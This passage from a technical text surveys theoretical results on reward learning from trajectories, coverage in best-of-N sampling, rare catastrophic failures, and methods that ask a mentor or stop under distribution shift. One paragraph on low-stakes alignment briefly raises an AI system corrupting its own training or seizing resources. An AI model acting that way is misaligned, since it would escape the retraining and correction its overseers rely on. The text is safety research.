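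The data in this example have an unusual property, because the second action always depends on the first. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, assume instead that a single policy recorded the data and that its choices depend only on the current state. With independent coin tosses, for example, AA would appear in a quarter of the trajectories. Under this assumption, single-step coverage is enough. Let $f(\tau)$ be the total error of a reward model along a trajectory $\tau$, and let $C$ be the largest single-step density ratio between a policy $\pi$ and the data. Up to constants and logarithms, they prove

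$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\lesssim H^3\,C\;\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

Errors at different steps can cancel in the data and then add up under another policy, but the proof shows that such cancellation also makes some recorded totals wrong. Suppose two routes lead to the same state, and the reward model is off by 0.5 on one route and correct on the other. The recorded policy continues from that state in the same way whichever route it took, so later errors cannot make the total correct for both routes. A small error on the totals therefore means that, at nearly every well-visited state, the error accumulated so far is almost the same for all routes. States where this fails are rare in the data, and a policy with a small $C$ rarely visits them either.

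Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the exact price of having one label per trajectory. Each label is a noisy number whose average is the total reward. Their pessimistic algorithm fits a reward for each step to these totals and, under realizability and completeness assumptions, loses at most about

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C^\star}{n}}$$

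after $n$ trajectories. A lower bound matches this rate in $H$ and $n$ even when nothing in the environment is random. Rough arithmetic explains it. If one action is better than another by $\Delta$ at each of $H$ steps, a policy that always chooses wrongly loses $\varepsilon=H\Delta$. The noise in the total can be of size $H$, so detecting a difference of $\Delta$ takes about $H^2/\Delta^2=H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. With a reward label at every step, the corresponding lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For ten steps, single labels therefore cost about ten times as many trajectories.

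The same rate holds for comparisons between trajectories, apart from factors that depend on the preference model and can be large. For example, Jia and colleagues' bound for preferences contains $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest total reward. This factor is about 500 million when $V_{\max}=10$.

These results help much less than they seem to for language models that choose one token at a time. In that setting, the state is the entire text so far, and the last state contains the whole response. Single-step coverage at the last token is therefore the same as trajectory coverage, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem is more useful for tasks such as robot control, where many histories lead to the same state.

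The objective can also make offline learning harder. Ren and Xie prove that when a trajectory succeeds only if every step is right, as in a proof, any offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even if $C^\star$ is at most 2. With 30 steps and a million trajectories, the worst-case expected loss is still almost 0.25, because almost every recorded trajectory fails and its label doesn't indicate which step was wrong. A data source that often succeeds would avoid this particular difficulty.

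If a learner can restart from intermediate steps, it can turn outcomes into step-level scores by completing the trajectory many times from each point. Summing action values along a path can rank a worse path higher, because it counts later rewards more than once. Suppose $x$ earns 1 immediately and nothing later, while $y$ earns nothing immediately and 0.9 at the next step. The sums are 1 for $x$ and $0.9+0.9=1.8$ for $y$. The advantage, which is the action value minus the value of the state, avoids this problem. By the performance difference lemma, summing any fixed policy's advantages ranks all policies exactly as the true return does. Jia and colleagues show that an approximate advantage also works, with a loss that depends on its error and on the coverage of all policies.

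### The coverage principle

A pretrained model can also be judged by whether its own samples cover good responses. Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it can succeed only if a good response is among them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile of a model $\hat\pi$ with respect to a target distribution $\pi$ as

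$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\Big],$$

where $x$ is a random prompt and $y$ a complete response. It is the share of the target's responses that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the target does, so lower values are better.

If the target always gives the one correct response, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of prompts on which the model gives that response with probability $1/N$ or less. A response with probability $5/N$ appears among $N$ samples 99% of the time, while one with probability $0.1/N$ appears less than 10% of the time. More generally, the paper proves that with a reward that reliably separates right responses from wrong ones, a number of samples proportional to $N$ gives a loss of at most order $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, and that for some tasks the loss cannot be smaller than that order.

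Developers usually measure pretraining by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the data. Apart from a constant that depends only on the data, this is the KL divergence, the average of the logarithm of the ratio above. An average can hide a few very large ratios. Compare two models on prompts that each have a single correct response:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
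| Probability of the correct response | 10% on every prompt | 100% on nine prompts in ten, 0.0001% on the tenth |
| KL divergence | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ | 0 | 10% |
| Success with one sample | 10% | 90% |
| Success with 100 samples | 99.997% | 90% |

Model B has the lower cross-entropy and is much better with one sample, but model A is better with 100 samples. Similarly, in experiments on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence improved throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well for small $N$, but coverage predicted it better for large $N$.

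A low KL divergence implies some coverage, because $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\mathrm{KL}/\log(N/e)$ for $N>e$. But this bound gives an estimate of about $e^{\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon}$ samples for a failure rate of $\varepsilon$. For model A and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is $10^{20}$ samples, although 29 are enough. The estimate also gets worse for longer responses, because the divergence for a whole response generally grows with the number of tokens. In the experiments, the KL divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to response length, while coverage didn't change with length.

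*The Coverage Principle* also explains why training on next-token prediction can give good coverage even when the cross-entropy for whole responses is high. Suppose one of two possible responses has probability 0.001 and is missing from 1,000 training examples. The maximum-likelihood model gives it probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Yet the model misses only 0.1% of the target distribution, so $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 0.001 for every large $N$. More generally, if the model class contains the data distribution, the bound on coverage does not depend explicitly on response length and improves as $N$ grows. A related result for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss also treats a whole episode as a single example.

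That result applies to the best-fitting model. For a simplified class of language models, the paper finds that ordinary stochastic gradient descent brings back a dependence on length and normalising the gradients removes it.

Coverage of the training data helps with a task only if the data contain good responses to it. If 10% of the data's responses to a prompt are correct and a model fails to cover 0.2% of the responses, the uncovered ones might all be correct, in which case the model misses 2% of the correct responses. Developers usually can't compute the coverage profile because they don't know the probabilities under the data distribution, though in distillation they can if the teacher's probabilities are available. On tasks with an automatic checker, they can measure the success of best-of-$N$ directly.

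Without such a checker, a learned reward model has to pick the best response, and large values of $N$ become risky. Best-of-$N$ raises the probability of any response by at most a factor of $N$, so with 16 samples the invented date from the museum example is chosen at most 0.16% of the time. With 10,000 samples, the date appears at least once 63% of the time, and the reward model picks it whenever it appears.

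## Rare and irreversible failures

A bound on expected loss limits the probability of a disaster to at most that bound divided by the return lost in the disaster. If returns range from 0 to 10 and a disaster reduces the return from 10 to 0, an average loss of 0.01 still allows 1,000 disasters in a million episodes.

To rule out such disasters at a rate of one in a million, the average loss must be below 0.00001. For online reinforcement learning with 10 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 10, the minimax rate reaches that level after about 500 trillion episodes, ignoring constants, and permits up to 500 million complete failures during those episodes. Behaviour cloning needs fewer episodes because its bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With 1,000 candidate policies and a deterministic expert, about 7 million recorded episodes reduce the share of episodes in which the learned policy ever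 disagrees with the expert to the order of one in a million, but only for the starting states in the recordings.

Low regret gives even less protection, because the number of failures it allows keeps growing. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in round $t$ is $0.1/\sqrt t$. Over 10,000 rounds, the average chance is 0.2% and still falling. But the chances add up to about 20, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round is about two in a billion. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that the theory of online reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by assuming that either no action has irreversible effects or the environment resets after each episode.

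### What a clean test record shows

Developers can also run a finished policy many times and count its failures. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ runs contain no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\log 20}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

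| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure during the test raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is $1.5/n$, half the $3/n$ limit, it completes $n$ runs without a failure only 22% of the time.

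Repeated runs of the same case are not independent tests. Suppose a tester gives a language model 100 prompts, samples 100 responses to each, and sees no failures. If failure depends mainly on the prompt, the tester learns little more from these 10,000 responses than from 100, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

The limit also applies only to the distribution of cases in the test. If some cases are up to 100 times as common in actual use as in the test, the density-ratio inequality raises the limit to $300/n$. If 1% of the cases in actual use are of a kind the test never included, the policy could fail on all of them, however large $n$ is.

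### When retraining can correct the error

Some failures do little harm if someone notices them and retrains the policy. In *low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but training on the new inputs corrects it before much harm accumulates. In a high-stakes situation, one decision can do harm that no later training reverses.

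Christiano makes the definition precise with two numbers. The first, $\rho$, is the most that one decision can change the total outcome if an aligned system makes every later decision. This is much like the recoverability $u$ from imitation learning, with an aligned system in place of the expert. The second, $k$, is the delay before new data can influence the system, counted in decisions. The goal is to come within order

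$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt T$$

of an aligned system's total after $T$ decisions. For example, suppose each decision of a translation service is worth at most 1, and the developer retrains the system every 1,000 decisions. After 100 million decisions, the expression is 10 million, or 10% of the largest possible total. After 10 billion, it is 1%. If one decision could destroy the whole service, $\rho$ would be as large as the total, and the bound would be useless.

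For $k=1$, Christiano writes the shortfall as a sum over decisions, much as the performance difference lemma does. An online learner with a convex loss keeps this sum small. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so he expects a similar bound for them only on heuristic grounds.

A more serious objection is that retraining can correct an error only if some signal reveals it. The argument holds only if someone can compute how good each decision was, and Christiano concedes that feedback on some decisions takes years. He also warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands. Each step is low-stakes, but nobody corrects any of them.

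The low-stakes premise can also fail. It requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources, which depends on the systems' capabilities and access. A good record on ordinary decisions is no evidence that this requirement is met. Running many copies of a system also weakens the premise, because a million copies can make the same mistake before the next round of training, which makes $k$ very large. Christiano presents the low-stakes case as one half of the alignment problem and handling catastrophes as the other.

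### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

One way to handle high stakes is to let the learner act only when it is confident that a trusted person would act the same way. Cohen and colleagues prove guarantees for an imitator of this kind in an environment that never resets. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator chooses an action. At each step it does the following:

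1. It ranks the candidates by weight. It keeps a candidate if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, $\theta$, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

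Suppose three candidates have weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The imitator keeps the first two and drops the third, because 0.05 is less than a tenth of the combined weight of 1. If the first candidate would water a plant with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6, the imitator waters it with probability 0.6, leaves it alone with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. It would not ask if both candidates gave the same probabilities.

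As long as the true demonstrator is among the kept candidates, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Each action's probability, including the times the imitator asks, is at most $1+\theta$ times its probability under the demonstrator. An action the demonstrator never takes therefore has probability zero. Actions the demonstrator rarely takes can become slightly more common, and these increases can multiply over a long run.

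If the true demonstrator has prior weight $w$, it stays among the kept candidates forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. With $A$ actions, the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time is at most

$$\Lambda=\frac{A}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The imitator therefore asks less and less often, but it may never stop asking. For example, if $\theta$ were $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the expected number of questions asked by then would grow like $2\sqrt t$.

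The main theorem concerns any event that would have probability $p$ within $t$ steps if the demonstrator made every decision. Apart from a smaller correction, the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true demonstrator is still among the kept candidates is at most

$$\frac{t^2\Lambda}{\big(\log\frac{t^2\Lambda}{27p}\big)^3}.$$

This bound tends to zero as $p$ does, so an event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. The theorem holds however bad the event is, but it assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it.

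Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants four features, such as vegetarian options, to appear with particular frequencies, and quits once the recommendations clearly don't match. With 531,441 candidate models of the agent and $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator queried the agent roughly 487 times in 32,768 steps. Clients make requests in only three of every eight steps, so it queried the agent on about 4% of requests. No client quit in any of 20 runs, which by the formula for clean tests puts the chance of losing a client during a run below 14%.

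The theorem is far too weak to explain this success. If all candidates start with equal weight, the imitator drops the true agent with probability at most five in a billion. But $\Lambda$ is about $10^{50}$, and the bound on an event's probability falls below 1 only if $p$ has more than $10^{19}$ zeros after the decimal point.

All these results assume that the true demonstrator is on the list of candidates. The list can be as broad as all programs that run in linear time, but this gives each program a tiny prior weight, about $2^{-1000}$ for a program of 1,000 bits. The bound on queries grows like $1/w^4$, because $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings no computational model will match a real demonstrator exactly. They also have no general method for choosing $\alpha$, because it depends on the unknown $w$.

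### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference because it is often intractable in complex environments. Their learner asks a mentor for help when a situation is too different from those it has asked about before. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the objective is the product of these payoffs, the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The learner never sees the payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own, and the aim is for total regret, not just the average per round, to tend to zero.

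They first prove that asking for help is not enough in general. If a learner asks in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case probability of catastrophe tends to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range has 30,000 sections, each with its own right action. If the learner asks 1,000 times in a million rounds, it has no information about at least 29,000 sections and picks the wrong action in about half of them. A wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 120,000 on average. Over the million rounds, these risks add up to about 4, so the learner has only about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

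Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. The second, local generalisation, is that an action the mentor would take for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs, with the extra risk being at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the inputs.

The algorithm asks the mentor at random from time to time and gives more weight to candidate policies that agree with the answers. In other rounds, it draws a candidate according to these weights. It then finds the earlier input most similar to the current one among those where the mentor took the action that the candidate proposes. If that input is too different from the current one, the algorithm asks the mentor instead of acting. The random questions limit how many mistakes the algorithm makes, and the similarity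 check limits the risk from each one. The product of these two limits tends to zero.

If $d$ numbers describe each input, then after $T$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret and the number of questions are at most

$$T^{-1/(2d+1)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{(4d+1)/(4d+2)}.$$

For a million rounds and $d=1$, this gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. For $d=10$, the regret is 0.52 with 720,000 questions, so the learner needs help in most rounds and still has no useful guarantee. The constants include $L$, which is large when a small difference between situations can be fatal, as at the edge of a cliff. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the learner could never make a mistake, and Plaut and colleagues show that no algorithm can achieve this in general.

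The result also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe with probability 10%, a learner with zero regret would too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system.

A learner can easily avoid catastrophe if it doesn't have to do anything useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore consider a learner that has to earn reward in a decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. They prove that both its regret and the number of questions it asks a mentor can grow more slowly than the number of steps. Without resets, low regret limits the probability of an early disaster. Suppose the mentor earns the maximum reward of 1 per step for a million steps, and a disaster forfeits all later reward. If the learner's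 regret is 1,000, the probability of a disaster in the first half is at most 0.2%, because such a disaster would forfeit at least 500,000 in reward. Low regret does not rule out a disaster in the last few steps, because little reward would be left to forfeit.

### Stopping when the environment has changed

Both methods need someone to answer questions while the policy runs. If nobody is available, the policy can at least stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies imitation when the environment changes after training. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only the states the same expert visited in the new one. For example, a self-driving car developer might have full records from its own vehicles but only dashcam videos from another city.

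The SeqRejectron algorithm finds all the candidate policies that match every recorded action and picks one of them to act. It then uses the recordings from the new environment to choose a small group of the others as validators. The chosen policy runs until any validator would act differently, and then it stops.

In the pot plant example, an expert's notebook from a dry greenhouse has no entries on waterlogged soil. Photographs from a greenhouse with a leaking roof show waterlogged soil, but not what the expert did about it. Candidates that match the notebook may differ on what to do with waterlogged soil, so the learner stops the first time it encounters any.

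A few validators are enough because of symmetry. If $K$ validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution over the matching candidates, then on any recording, each of the $K+1$ policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy. So the challenger disagrees strictly before every validator with probability at most $1/(K+1)$, or 5% for 19 validators. By a minimax argument, there is a way to choose the validators at random so that the same bound holds against every possible challenger, including the unknown expert.

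With a deterministic expert whose policy is among the candidates, the share of training-environment episodes in which the policy stops and its relative loss in the new environment both shrink like $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, for $n$ recordings of each kind. For 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, the bounds with all their constants are:

| Recordings of each kind | Share of training-environment episodes with a stop | Loss before stopping in the new environment, as a share of the largest possible cost |
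|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | at most 12% | at most 49% |
| 1,000,000 | at most 1.1% | at most 4.8% |

The policy achieves this guarantee by abstaining, and the theorem doesn't limit how often it abstains in the new environment. If the new environment is different enough, the policy may stop at the first step of every episode. The loss is also still an average, so a disaster in 1% of episodes is consistent with the second row.

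Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example if a car stops on a motorway. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over when the policy stops. The loss then covers the whole episode, so it includes the harm from leaving the expert in a position it cannot recover from.

If the expert is stochastic, any method that runs one of the candidate policies may need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ labelled recordings to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a deterministic expert. If even the best candidate departs from the expert in a share $\Delta$ of episodes, the guarantee contains a term of order $\sqrt\Delta$. For $\Delta=1\%$, $\sqrt\Delta$ is 10%.

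Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated spacecraft landing, with wind only in the new environment. With 30 recordings of each kind, three validators and a suitable threshold, the learner rarely handed over control without wind and did so much more often in wind. The experiment used a heuristic instead of the procedure the theorem covers, so it supports the idea of validators more than the numerical guarantee.

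### Planning for the worst nearby environment

A policy that can neither ask for help nor stop has to choose its actions cautiously. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning takes a nominal environment, such as a simulator, and a set of environments close to it, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over the set. The user chooses the size of the set, because the real environment may differ from the simulator however much data the simulator provides. Pessimistic offline learning has a similar objective, but its set shrinks as the data grow.

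Chen and colleagues describe two ways to measure closeness. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, so a radius of 0.01 lets the least favourable environment move 1% of the probability to any state. The other is the chi-squared divergence from the previous section, here without the factor of 1/2. A set based on it cannot give any probability to an outcome that the simulator treats as impossible. With a radius of 0.01 in both cases, a disaster can become this likely at a given step:

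| Probability in the simulator | Total variation | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 2% | 2% |

A chi-squared set therefore gives no protection against a disaster that the simulator leaves out.

A robust policy loses some return if the simulator is accurate. Suppose one action has a 99.99% chance of leading to a state worth 10 and a 0.01% chance of leading to a state worth 0. Another action gives a reward of 9.95 immediately and ends the episode. In the simulator, the first action is worth 9.999. With a total variation radius of 0.01, its worst-case value is about 9.90, so the robust policy takes the second action and gives up 0.049. If the true chance of reaching the state worth 0 is 1.01%, the robust policy gains 0.051 by taking the second action.

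The choice of set also affects how much data the learner needs. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner can sample every state and action in the simulator. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $\gamma=0.99$ and a radius of 0.1, a total variation set requires about a tenth as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning, while a chi-squared set requires 11 to 33 times as many as ordinary reinforcement learning.

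Total variation reduces the number of samples needed because it allows for very harsh environments. At every step, the least favourable environment can raise the probability of moving to the worst state by up to 10 percentage points. This brings the worst-case values of different states closer together and makes them easier to estimate. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, it could also mean about ten extra moves to the worst state, and a policy suited to those conditions may sacrifice a lot of return in an ordinary environment. The sample bounds do not limit this loss, because they compare policies only by their worst-case value. That value is still an expected return, so the learned policy can lead to a disaster if the disaster is rare enough in every environment in the set.
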